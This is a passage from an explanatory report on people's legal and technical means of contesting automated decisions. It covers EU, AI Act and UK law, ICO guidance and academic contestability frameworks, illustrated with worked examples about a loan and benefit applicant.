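*SCHUFA* established who owes people an explanation of a credit score, and the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling (2025) addressed what that explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found that she could not afford it.

CK asked the credit agency how it had assessed her. The agency replied that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which did not explain the refusal. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the law by not telling her enough, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to demand more information.

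CK went to another Austrian court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule over the surrounding year, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true.

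The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. This right mainly exists to let people use Article 22(3), because they cannot properly contest a decision whose reasons they do not understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet the requirement, since most people could not follow them. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

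This standard is sensible for someone like Nadia if the agency has her data wrong. If it attributed another person's unpaid phone bill to her, for example, she could obtain her personal data under a separate part of the GDPR, find the bill and demand a correction. The standard is less helpful if her data is accurate but the formula gives too much weight to her address. A short description might tell her that the agency used her address, but she would need something closer to the expert's list to show that the formula weighted it too heavily.

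The agency had also claimed trade secrecy. The CJEU held that a company making this claim must show the material to the regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. It rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever disclosure would reveal a trade secret. A German credit agency would therefore have to submit its secrecy claim to a regulator or court, whereas the owner of COMPAS has kept its calculations out of court in some American cases.

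CK's case also shows how slow this route can be. The CJEU ruled in February 2025, more than five years after the first Austrian judgment in her favour, and the case then had to return to Vienna. A €10 phone contract alone would not justify such long litigation, but later applicants can rely on the ruling without repeating the process.

### How much procedure the law leaves open

Nadia now has her data and an explanation, and writes to the bank to contest the refusal. Article 22(3) does not specify what the bank must do next.

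Kaminski and Urban wrote their article mainly for American lawmakers, whose proposals relied on regulating whole systems in advance. They argue that individuals should also have a right to contest AI decisions, based on due process, the American constitutional tradition of fair procedure. They compare designs for such a right by whether the law uses contestation rules or standards, and by whether it provides only a procedure or also gives people substantive rights, which determine when the challenger should win.

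Together, these distinctions produce four types. For Nadia's loan, they might look like this:

| | Procedure only | Procedure and a substantive right |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | A trained employee must reply within 30 days, but the law sets no test for reversing the refusal | The same employee and deadline apply, and the bank must reverse a refusal based on another person's debt |
| **Standard** | The bank must let Nadia contest the refusal in some suitable way | The bank chooses the process, but must reverse a refusal based on another person's debt |

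Article 22(3), on its own, belongs in the bottom-left box. Other parts of the GDPR add that organisations must normally respond to a request within one month, which they can extend by two more, and that people have a right to have inaccurate data corrected. Nadia can also complain to a regulator or sue.

The bank can still choose who reviews the refusal and what evidence counts, and it need not suspend the decision during the review. An employee could read her letter and reply that the bank had reconsidered and stood by its decision. She would struggle to show that this broke Article 22(3).

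Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that such a reading makes the right too narrow. On this view, contesting a decision must involve more than having a human look at it or registering a general objection, since Article 22(3) lists human intervention separately. Organisations would have to design their systems from the start so that people could argue against the results. The argument from the wording is strong, but it does not establish which design would be enough for a bank, for example.

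American law on credit card billing disputes is much more specific than Article 22. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and no later than 90 days. A rule this precise works because most billing disputes are alike. Article 22 has to cover hospitals, employers and banks, so lawmakers had a good reason to leave it general. The drawback is that the organisation Nadia is challenging designs the process she must use.

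### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a different right, which lets people ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to high-risk systems in listed fields such as employment, education, credit and public benefits. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person believes has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

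Article 86 is wider than Article 22 because it also applies when a person made the final decision. If an employee had carefully considered a high-risk AI system's recommendation and then refused Nadia's loan, she would have no right to contest under Article 22 but could still ask for an explanation under Article 86.

She would not get a reviewer or a new decision. The explanation might help her complain under another law, but Article 86 itself would not give her a way to dispute the refusal. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Since *Dun & Bradstreet*, people have had a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions, so Article 86 adds most where a person was involved in the decision.

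The list of high-risk uses has gaps too. It includes systems that assess creditworthiness, for example, but not those that detect financial fraud. The AI Act is not meant to cover software that follows only rules written by people, so it probably would not apply to the payroll match that ended Nadia's benefit.

It is not entirely clear when people will start to benefit from Article 86. The AI Act's main duties on listed high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), EU lawmakers split the AI Act amendments from a wider package of reforms because they needed to extend the deadline quickly. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that member states' representatives confirmed a compromise on 13 May.

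Article 86 is in a later chapter, on remedies, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the chapter whose duties the amendment postponed, so a bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027. Until a court rejects that argument or the date arrives, Nadia would be safer relying on the GDPR.

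### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

The wider package, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would have replaced the ban in Article 22 with a list of circumstances in which organisations may automate decisions. It would also have let a company treat automation as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's chamber of labour, objected that this would move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. The practical difference might have been modest, because the permitted circumstances resembled the existing exceptions and people would have kept the right to contest. The change to "necessary" mattered more. Nadia can currently argue that the bank did not need to automate her refusal because an employee could have read her file, but she would lose that argument under the Commission's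 version.

Member states seem to have had doubts, since a compromise text that the Council's presidency circulated on 20 February 2026 left Article 22 unchanged, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this but objected to other parts of the package. The compromise was a draft for negotiation, and the European Parliament also has to agree to any final text. The AI Act amendment passed separately and did not alter Article 22.

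### Britain's principle without a duty

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, with five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields. Under the fifth, "contestability and redress", people should, where appropriate, be able to contest an AI decision or outcome that "is harmful or creates material risk of harm". A challenge therefore depends on some kind of harm, as it does in one passage of the EU expert group's guidelines.

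The government did not put the principles into law. The white paper said that its approach would create no new rights or routes to redress for the time being, and the government asked regulators to clarify the existing ones. The government expected to introduce a duty for regulators to "have due regard" to the principles later, when Parliament had time.

In February 2024 the British government asked leading regulators to explain their approach to AI by the end of April. On contestability, they mostly pointed to rules they already had. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks, cited its rules on handling complaints, and the Information Commissioner's Office relied on data protection law.

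The value of the principle therefore depends on the sector. If a British bank refused Nadia a loan, she could complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can make decisions that bind the bank. If software rejected her job application, she could use data protection law, or sue if she suspected discrimination, but recruitment has no comparable ombudsman.

Existing regulators know their industries, and a bank customer already has a better way to contest a decision than a new AI regulator would probably provide. But under this approach, a regulator could satisfy the government by describing its existing complaints procedures, and no one was responsible for people whose complaints no regulator covered. The promised AI bill had still not appeared in November 2026, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026).

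### The British rules since February 2026

Parliament instead dealt with contestability in a data law, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which replaced the British version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that these articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

British law no longer generally bans organisations from making significant decisions by purely automated means, but it sets two restrictions. An organisation that uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, needs explicit consent or a strong public-interest reason set out in law. Organisations also may not rely on "recognised legitimate interests" for these decisions. These are purposes that Parliament has approved in advance and for which organisations need not weigh the effects on people.

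Under Article 22C, every organisation that makes such decisions must have safeguards that:

- give the person information about the decision
- let them make representations about it
- let them obtain human intervention
- let them contest it

These safeguards apply whichever legal basis the organisation relies on, so Nadia has the same rights against a government agency as against a bank. That makes the British text clearer for her than Article 22(3). The change mainly tidies the law, because the Data Protection Act 2018 already gave similar protection for decisions authorised by law.

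The police have more freedom. They may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as national security or protecting an investigation, so a suspect might never learn about the decision. The police must then reconsider it themselves, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable.

The three sets of rules differ as follows:

| Question | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 86 | British Articles 22A–22D |
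|---|---|---|---|
| May an organisation fully automate a significant decision? | Only under an exception | Not covered | Usually, with restrictions |
| Do people have rights if a human made the final decision? | Not if the human's role was real | Yes | Not if the human's role was meaningful |
| Can they get an explanation? | Yes, through Article 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Can they contest the decision? | Yes | No | Yes |

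### What the ICO expects of organisations

The ICO published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a trained person should consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the outcome for human involvement to be meaningful. They must review every decision before the organisation applies it. Spot checks don't count, because some people's cases would go unchecked.

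An officer who approved Nadia's refusal in a batch of 300 would clearly fail this test. So would the assessors in Australia's aged-care scheme, who enter people's answers but can't change the funding level. The ICO says a decision can still be solely automated if a human only enters the data.

The ICO's definition of a decision is less helpful to Nadia. The system has to assess a person's details in some way, and "applying a rule that a human has already set" is not enough. The ICO's example is a shop that decides in advance which payment cards to accept. Nadia's agency could argue that its software also only applied an existing rule when it added up her pay and compared it with a limit that Parliament had set.

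She could reasonably answer that the ICO's examples of a decision also include software evaluating entitlement to a benefit through profiling, and that assessing someone's economic situation can be profiling. But the agency might reply that it had only done a calculation. Canada's directive leaves a similar doubt. The ICO could settle the question by stating that a rule is no longer simple when the system has to work out a disputed fact.

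The draft guidance is stronger on what should happen after a decision. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says that organisations should explain the particular decision instead of just repeating their privacy policy. They should state which factors contributed, whether another organisation's data influenced the result and how to challenge it. The letter about Nadia's loan might name the credit agency and mention the unpaid phone bill, so she would know immediately that something was wrong.

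The reviewer should see all the relevant data, consider any new evidence and be able to change the decision. Organisations must act on a challenge within one month, or three if the challenge is complex. The ICO also wants them to monitor how often reviewers change decisions, because frequent changes may point to a fault in the system. This monitoring could help affected people who never complained, if the organisation then looks for them.

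The ICO's guidance covers contesting itself in only a few sentences. Organisations must have a process for it, which "doesn't have to be complicated", and the ICO expects people to make representations, ask for human intervention and contest a decision at the same time. This is practical, but it treats contesting as much the same as asking for a human review, which is the reading Sarra rejects. The guidance makes the British right more like a rule in Kaminski and Urban's sense, but it still gives reviewers no test for when a challenge should succeed.

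All this is provisional. The consultation has closed, and ICO's *Technology* page dates the final version to winter 2026. The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). In November 2026, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described that work as forthcoming. A new body, the Information Commission, has replaced the ICO.

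### For and against the looser rule

The ICO describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

The old ban could push organisations into artificial arrangements. An employer with 5,000 applications for 50 jobs had to show that automation was necessary for a contract or ask applicants for explicit consent, which people who need work are hardly free to refuse. It could also have an employee click "approve" on each rejection and hope that this counted as human involvement. Under the new rules, the employer can automate openly and focus on notices and reviews. Applicants may also benefit if the software is more accurate than a tired recruiter.

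The weakness is that more people must now notice a mistake and challenge it to get it corrected. If the software wrongly rejects 100 of the 5,000 applicants and ten of them ask for a review, even a perfect reviewer would leave 90 mistakes in place. The old rule might have required a person to consider all 100 before the employer rejected them. Whether that would have been better depends on how many mistakes the person would have made, which the law doesn't require anyone to measure.

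Employers also still have much of the incentive to involve people only nominally, because under the new rules an employer that can show meaningful human involvement avoids all four safeguards. The explicit definition should make meaningful involvement harder to fake, but only if someone checks employers' claims.

Article 22D lets a minister make regulations declaring that certain kinds of human involvement are or are not meaningful, or that certain effects are or are not significant. A future government could decide that a brief human check of a benefit refusal was enough, which would remove the right to contest the refusal. Both Houses of Parliament would have to approve the regulations. A minister could also use the article to strengthen the safeguards, for instance by setting a shorter deadline.

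Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO studied recruitment and concluded that employers would need more safeguards than they seemed to have. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. These problems began under the old, stricter law. They suggest that many employers were not offering people a proper challenge even then, but they are not evidence that the new rule has failed.

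Enforcement may be the larger problem. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that in June 2026 critics accused the ICO of ignoring thousands of data protection complaints and threatened legal action. If an employer ignored Nadia's request for a review and the regulator did not act, she could ask a court to order the review, but somebody else would probably have the job by the time it did.

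## How researchers have tried to specify and measure contestability

Neither Australia's Principle 7 nor British law specifies when a challenge should succeed. Researchers in design, computer science and philosophy have tried to work out what a system needs for an outsider to check whether people can really challenge it.

### Eleven features and practices

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022), a widely cited paper from design research, draws on earlier studies to list five features a system should have and six practices for the people who build and run it. It argues that people should be able to object throughout a system's life, including before it makes any decisions. The table applies this list to Nadia's benefit agency and its payroll match.

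| Stage | Feature or practice | What the agency might do |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Safeguards set in advance (practice) | Decide which decisions software may not make alone |
| Design | "Agonistic" development, which treats disagreement as useful (practice) | Pay welfare advocates to argue against the payroll match |
| Design | Quality checks during development (practice) | Test the software on payroll files with known errors |
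| Use | Built-in safeguards (feature) | Hold back a refusal if two payments look identical |
| Use | Interactive control (feature) | Let Nadia correct her income before the decision is final |
| Use | Explanations (feature) | Print the $1,280 income figure in the letter |
| Use | Risk mitigation (practice) | Keep paying existing claimants while a dispute is open |
| Use | Quality checks after launch (practice) | Look for patterns in complaints |
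| Review | Requests for human review (feature) | Give an officer the power to replace the refusal |
| Review | Tools for outside scrutiny (feature) | Let an advocate measure how often the match is wrong |
| Review | Third-party oversight (practice) | Let an independent auditor inspect the system |

The design stage matters most for faults that reviewers can't fix case by case. An advocate who saw the plan for the payroll match might have asked what happens when an employer's file is wrong.

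But the framework is a guide for designers and does not set a pass mark. The agency could claim all eleven items even if it took six months over each review and never changed a decision.

### A formal definition

Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, try to supply a more exact test. They reviewed 92 papers, using a language model to help extract definitions, and then wrote their own definition in mathematical form. It has two conditions:

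- **Explanation-level contestability.** For every decision *d* and every stakeholder *s*, the system provides an explanation that leads to some action *c*. That action must be one of the available ways to challenge the system, and *s* must be capable of taking it.
- **System-level contestability.** For every stakeholder *s*, there is at least one input *x* that produces a decision open to a successful challenge. A challenge succeeds if it corrects the decision or changes the system, for instance by prompting an audit or an update to the model.

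The reference to capability in the first condition is useful. If Nadia has no internet access, an online appeal form does not count.

The second condition is weaker than it looks. It requires only one winnable challenge per person, so an agency that readily corrected small underpayments but never reversed a refusal could meet it. It also does not depend on whether the challenger was right, so an agency that granted every appeal, including baseless ones, would meet it too.

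Moreira and colleagues combine the two conditions with a success rate:

Contestability = α × (explanation level) + β × (system level) + γ × (lowest success rate of any stakeholder)

Using the lowest rate stops a good average from hiding people who always lose. But a low success rate can also mean that the original decisions were correct, so an agency that never made a mistake would get a lower score. Moreira and colleagues give no values for α, β and γ, and they score their case studies on a different scale.

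They divide the ways to challenge a system into two groups. "By design" mechanisms need a model that people can inspect, which would let Nadia see the rule applied to her and dispute one part of it. "Post-hoc" mechanisms are for models that nobody can readily follow, and use approximate explanations, audits, appeals and complaints from outside the model. A list of 21 criteria covers both groups, and includes protection from retaliation and published figures on how often challengers win.

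### Scoring Nadia's agency

Moreira and colleagues score a system's contestability from 0 to 1, based on eight properties. For each property, an assessor divides the system's points by the maximum and multiplies the result by a weight. The eight results add up to the score.

Suppose the agency now prints the income figure in its letters and lets any claimant ask for a free review. It keeps partial records and audits itself, but still has no check for duplicated payments.

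| Property | Weight | Points | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | 2 of 2 | 0.300 |
| Openness to contestation | 0.12 | 2 of 2 | 0.120 |
| Traceability (records) | 0.12 | 5 of 10 | 0.060 |
| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 | 0 of 1 | 0.000 |
| Adaptivity | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Auditing | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Ease of contestation | 0.07 | 4 of 10 | 0.028 |
| Explanation quality, as users rate it | 0.07 | 30 of 50 | 0.042 |
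| **Total** | **1.00** | | **0.650** |

The agency then abolishes reviews. It loses all its points for openness and ease, and its score falls to 0.502. Next it adds a check for duplicated payments and hires an outside auditor, which raises the score to 0.672. That is higher than it was before the agency abolished reviews, although claimants can no longer challenge anything. A system that nobody can contest could score up to 0.81.

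This happens because openness and ease have a combined weight of only 0.19, while explainability has 0.30. Moreira and colleagues let assessors choose other weights that keep the same order of priority, but as long as the scores are added together, a high score on some properties can always make up for a zero on others. Multiplying the total by the openness score would fix this particular flaw.

The case studies raise doubts about consistency too. Moreira and colleagues score a hospital's X-ray system at 0.551 and also assess a bank's loan system and a news recommender, without naming the organisations that run them. The paper's first version lists the bank's total as 0.44, but the rows add up to 0.513. The bank also gets full marks for safeguards even though, according to the text, it offers no guarantee against retaliation. Without those marks it would score 0.393.

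Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that the scale depends on subjective judgments. It can help a single assessor find a system's weak points or compare two versions of the system, but none of its eight properties measures whether people with good cases win.

### A loan refusal and its explanation

Explainability gets the largest weight on the scale, yet a clear and accurate explanation may tell a person nothing about whether the decision was wrong. Suppose Nadia asks a bank for a loan of €2,000. The bank's model gives everyone 50 points, adds one for each €50 of monthly income, subtracts 12 for each unpaid debt, and approves anyone with at least 70. Nadia earns €1,400 a month, and the bank's file shows one unpaid phone bill:

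50 + 28 − 12 = 66

The bank refuses her and sends a counterfactual explanation: it would have approved the loan if she earned €1,600 a month. This is true, since 50 + 32 − 12 = 70. She now knows that another €200 a month would get her the loan. But the explanation would be the same in each of these situations:

- The bill is hers, and people with an unpaid bill really are that much riskier. The refusal was right by the bank's own standards.
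- The bill belongs to somebody else with the same name. Her score should have been 78, and the bank should have approved the loan.
- The bill is hers, but the model exaggerates the risk. With a fairer penalty of 5 points she would have scored 73.

A different counterfactual, that the bank would have approved her if she had no unpaid debts, would have alerted her to somebody else's bill in her records. But the bank chooses which counterfactual to send. Huang and Grote point out that its interests may conflict with hers, so it could pick one that reveals little. For errors in the data, they recommend showing people their records and asking them to confirm the details are correct.

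Discrimination is harder to find this way because it may depend on a combination of characteristics. An employer's model might reject a woman who is not white and accept an otherwise identical white man, even though changing only her race or only her sex would make no difference. Somebody would have to test changes to every combination of characteristics. Two characteristics give three combinations, five give 31 and ten give 1,023.

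Huang and Grote therefore want people to choose their own counterfactuals, up to a limit, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the statistics. The limit protects privacy, because someone who could ask unlimited questions might be able to copy the model or infer other people's data. But it also makes people more likely to run out of questions before they find the problem.

### When a refusal should be reversed

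Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, consider only challenges that aim to reverse a decision. They separate three decisions that a bank might make about the same person:

- The ideal decision, *d\**, approves exactly those people who will repay.
- The warranted decision, *d(x)*, approves a person if the true probability of repayment, given their correct details *x*, is above the bank's chosen threshold.
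- The actual decision, *d̂(x̃)*, relies on the model's estimate of that probability and on the details in the bank's file, *x̃*. Both may be wrong.

A refusal is "normatively contestable" if it differs from the ideal decision, and "epistemically contestable" if it differs from the warranted one. Nadia can rarely prove that a refusal is normatively contestable, because nobody yet knows whether she would repay the loan. She can prove that it is epistemically contestable by showing that the bank has the wrong data or that its model misjudges people with her details.

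Both definitions hold the bank to its own standards, so it has little excuse for rejecting a well-supported challenge. But they don't help someone who thinks the threshold itself is too strict. Freiesleben and colleagues also leave out challenges based on discrimination, which they say other researchers already cover.

They prove that common explanation methods, even when combined with sound intuitions about how lending should work, show only that the model makes a mistake somewhere near the person's case. In an example adapted from theirs, a bank approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 50%. Paul's true chance is 20%, but the model estimates 40% and refuses him. Quinn is almost identical, with a true chance of 26%, but the model estimates 52% and approves her. Paul might reasonably complain that the bank treated two similar people differently, but its mistake was approving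 Quinn, whose true chance is also below 50%.

Freiesleben and colleagues also trained a model on 1,000 German credit records. It rejected one applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382, which seems absurd. They deliberately let this model fit its training data too closely, and it was right 68% of the time, while approving everybody would have been right about 70% of the time. The example shows that an explanation can expose odd behaviour, but it is poor evidence of how often real banks' models behave like this.

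### Evidence that could justify reversal

Wrong data is the simplest of the three kinds of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues propose. Nadia proves that the phone bill is not hers, someone enters the correct details, and her score rises from 66 to 78. To do this, she needs to be able to see the data and rerun the model with the correct details. The bank can hardly call the new result unreliable without casting doubt on its own model.

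She could also offer evidence that was not part of the model's input, such as three years of rent paid on time. This helps when her file is accurate but incomplete. The bank may have no model that can process rent records, so an employee would have to judge how much weight to give them.

Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a proof that, given ideal models, using more evidence leads to no more wrong decisions on average. The proof seems to hold only when the decision threshold is 50%. Suppose a bank approves only people with more than an 80% chance of repaying, and 200 applicants each have an 85% chance. It approves them all, and 30 don't repay. If new evidence instead showed that 100 of them had a 95% chance and the other 100 had a 75% chance, the bank would refuse the second group. Of those, 75 would have repaid, and five people in the first group would still default, so the bank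 would make 80 wrong decisions instead of 30.

The bank may still be better off, because a bad loan costs it more than a lost customer. The example doesn't justify ignoring Nadia's rent records, because the bank has already refused her, so more evidence can only help.

The third kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start it. Suppose the bank trains 100 versions that perform equally well overall, and 65 refuse Nadia while 35 approve her. Whichever decision is warranted, at least 35 versions are wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that the chance of error in her case is at least 35%.

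That figure describes the training process, but Nadia could easily misread it as at least a 35% chance that her own refusal is wrong. If refusal is the right decision, the 35 versions that approved her are wrong and the refusal she received is correct. The split is still a good reason for a person to review her file, because the result depended partly on chance. Even if all 100 versions had refused her, the refusal could still be wrong, because they might all have learned the same mistake from the same data.

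Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation may already entitle people to all this evidence, although they cite no court ruling that grants all of it. They accept that training extra models and reading people's submissions would be expensive, and that testing could reveal trade secrets, but reply that a company that cannot support proper challenges should perhaps not automate the decision. This argument is persuasive for a mortgage, but less so for a €10 phone contract.

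### A right to test the decision

Stewart proposes making this kind of testing a legal right. The proposal draws partly on the 168 legal cases mentioned earlier, in which the quality of the organisation's explanation seemed to make little difference. Among challengers with access to evidence about the system, those who received detailed explanations won 34 of 36 resolved cases, and those who received none won 33 of 35. The four challengers who had detailed explanations but no access all lost. That is far too few cases to prove much, and Stewart's tables give different totals for the challengers without access who lost (10 in one, 12 in another).

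Under the proposal, a person would have 30 days after a bad decision to request access to a test copy of the model that made it. They could submit up to 50 altered versions of their own application. The organisation would return each version's score, its ranking against other applicants and a margin of uncertainty, but would not have to reveal the model's internal workings. Any of these results would be grounds for appeal:

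- A change that should not matter turns a refusal into an acceptance, or the reverse.
- Such a change moves the person's ranking by more than 15 percentile points.
- It moves the ranking by more than 5 points when the person is within 10 points of the cut-off.
- At least three changes fit a known pattern of discrimination.

Stewart gives the example of Maria, a 58-year-old engineer whose hiring score is 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. The employer must then justify the difference to an independent adjudicator. It might argue that recent training matters for the job, so the higher score is grounds for questioning whether the employer discriminated by age, but doesn't prove it.

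The 15-point threshold is provisional. Stewart estimates that a 10-point threshold would flag about 40% of changes and a 20-point threshold about 8%, but does not describe the data behind these figures.

### Gaming, secrecy and cost

One objection is that applicants could use the tests to learn how to cheat. Stewart replies that 50 questions cover less than 1% of a complicated model's possible inputs. This is reasonable for complicated models, but Nadia's bank uses a simple one. If the bank returned exact scores, three well-chosen tests would reveal the 50 starting points, the value of each €50 of income and the penalty for a debt. Eleven tests would be enough to work out a formula that adds up ten factors. Returning a range instead of an exact score would make the formula harder to copy, but would also make small unfair effects harder to find.

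The effect of people learning the formula depends on what they can do with it. Someone who learns that debts lowered their score by 12 points may pay one off, which is good for the bank, but someone who learns that changing an answer the bank doesn't check would raise their score may lie. Huang and Grote also worry that better-off people are more able to take advantage of such knowledge.

For fraud detection and national security, Stewart would allow access only through licensed representatives or other intermediaries. If Nadia's agency refused her because of a high fraud score, she could not run the tests herself.

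Organisations could also cheat by making the test copy behave better than the real system. Stewart compares this to car makers cheating on emissions tests and proposes surprise inspections and penalties.

Stewart estimates that testing would add less than 10% to the cost of deploying a system. The estimate relies partly on American credit-report disputes. About 4% of consumers with active credit submit one each year, and each costs $5 to $10 to handle. Testing may well cost more, because correcting a credit record is fairly routine, whereas an employer that had to justify Maria's result might need a statistician and a lawyer.

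### What people and experts say they want

In *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022) studied how people judge different ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. Participants chose between hypothetical review processes that differed in who carried out the review, how they did it and how long it took. The researchers used a method called conjoint analysis to estimate from these choices how much each feature mattered. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. In a survey, they also rated human review with participation as the fairest.

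One reason they gave was that this process offered the best chance of a favourable outcome. That is understandable, but a process people prefer for this reason may not be more accurate. The findings support giving Nadia a person to talk to, but they don't show that the person would spot the duplicated payment.

Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation from European universities and public institutions for about 90 minutes each. The experts first sorted 40 cards, with labels such as "Requesting new decisions", into groups of their own choosing. They then discussed a system that France's family benefits agency uses to predict welfare fraud. The system covers 13 million households and flags about 100,000 a year for detailed investigation. Finally, the experts commented on a map of 648 academic articles.

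Many experts put the cards on explanations into a single group but spread those on contestation across headings such as appeals, auditing and control. Several did not know the research on "contestability", and one normally used the word "redress". This is a problem for anyone who wants a single standard for the whole subject, because a lawyer and a software designer may each think the other is responsible for a part that neither has covered.

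Schmude and colleagues also asked experts what a fictional claimant flagged for fraud should do. One thought she "doesn't stand a chance", because the system's choice of indicators was biased against people like her and she could do little about them. Others preferred collective challenges to patterns of decisions. Another warned that an agency that set up a proper process would be "submerged" by requests.

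The interviews help identify disagreements within the field, but 14 experts recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts can't show what claimants need. *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2024) comes closer by examining how people followed up and disputed real decisions about land ownership in rural India and affordable housing in American cities. People faced serious barriers to using their rights and often depended on lawyers or non-profit staff. The study covered public services in general rather than AI systems, but the barriers would probably remain if software made the decisions. The findings support Huang and Grote's call for case workers and suggest that a test tool alone would mostly help confident users.

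### What anyone has tried

None of these proposals seems to have had a full trial in a working system. Alfrink and colleagues later explored their ideas through a speculative design for city camera cars. Moreira and colleagues applied their scale to three systems, but did not report changing any of them and measuring the effect. Freiesleben and colleagues ran explanation methods on old credit records, without testing whether their three kinds of evidence would help real applicants. Stewart's right to test a decision is still only a proposal.

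Some of the parts have a longer history. Americans have been able to dispute errors in their credit reports since 1970, and now do so about 8 million times a year. Since 1968, civil rights groups in the United States have sent pairs of trained testers to landlords. The testers are not looking for a home themselves, and their applications differ only in a characteristic such as race.

A benefits agency could run a fairly simple trial in which a random half of refused claimants get their recorded data and a way to test corrections, while the other half get the usual letter. Independent officers would then recheck a sample from each group, including people who never complained, and count the wrong refusals that remained.

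## Objections to relying on principles and on individual appeals

Some critics expect appeals to achieve little, because few people appeal and each appeal fixes only one case. A trial could test this by counting the wrong refusals that go uncorrected. Other critics object that a voluntary principle gives organisations little reason to offer a proper appeal in the first place.

### Why principles work better in medicine

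Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, points out that many AI guidelines resemble the four principles of medical ethics: respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and acting justly. Those principles have influenced doctors, but Mittelstadt argues that their influence depended on four things that AI development lacks.

The first is a common aim. Doctors and patients both want the patient to be healthy, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. An AI company's main duty is to its shareholders. If a contractor built the software that refused Nadia's benefit because of a duplicated payroll entry, nobody on its staff had to put her interests first. The point applies less to government agencies, and Mittelstadt accepts that public institutions may have a built-in commitment to the public. But Robodebt's officials worked in such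 institutions, so that commitment is not enough.

Doctors have also revised their professional standards over centuries, often after terrible failures. Nazi experiments on prisoners led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and abuses in the Tuskegee syphilis study helped bring about new American research rules in the 1970s. AI developers come from many fields, have no comparable tradition and may never meet the people their work harms.

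Contestability has more established procedures to draw on than a principle such as fairness. Courts and tribunals have long reviewed official decisions, so a benefits agency can copy procedures that already work, though a company that screens job applicants has fewer to copy.

Third, hospitals have ethics committees and review boards that turn general principles into rules for particular treatments. AI developers have few proven methods for doing this. Agreement on a principle does not settle the details, since two agencies could both support a "timely" process and then set time limits of 14 and 140 days. Mittelstadt argues that each step from principle to rule needs its own justification.

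Finally, patients can sue a negligent doctor, and a medical board can take away the doctor's licence. Most software engineers do not need a licence, so being expelled from a professional body does not stop them from working.

Mittelstadt proposes remedies, including licensing the developers of high-risk systems and holding organisations responsible as well as individuals, and does not conclude that principles are worthless. He would count the approach as a success if it led to regulation that gave developers clear duties to the people affected. Seven years after Australia published Principle 7, its government has promised a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies but has not produced one.

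### Missing enforcement and vague words

Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 major guidelines and asked whether they affect decisions about AI, concluding "No, most often not." A company that ignores its own guidelines may damage its reputation but faces few other consequences. Hagendorff also argues that companies use guidelines to persuade lawmakers that no new law is necessary. But this is a theoretical argument about incentives, and Hagendorff did not measure how developers behaved before and after a guideline appeared.

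Hagendorff also noticed that guidelines most often mention values for which engineers can build technical fixes, such as privacy and fairness. An appeal process needs staff, time and the authority to change decisions, which may be one reason so few guidelines mention appeals.

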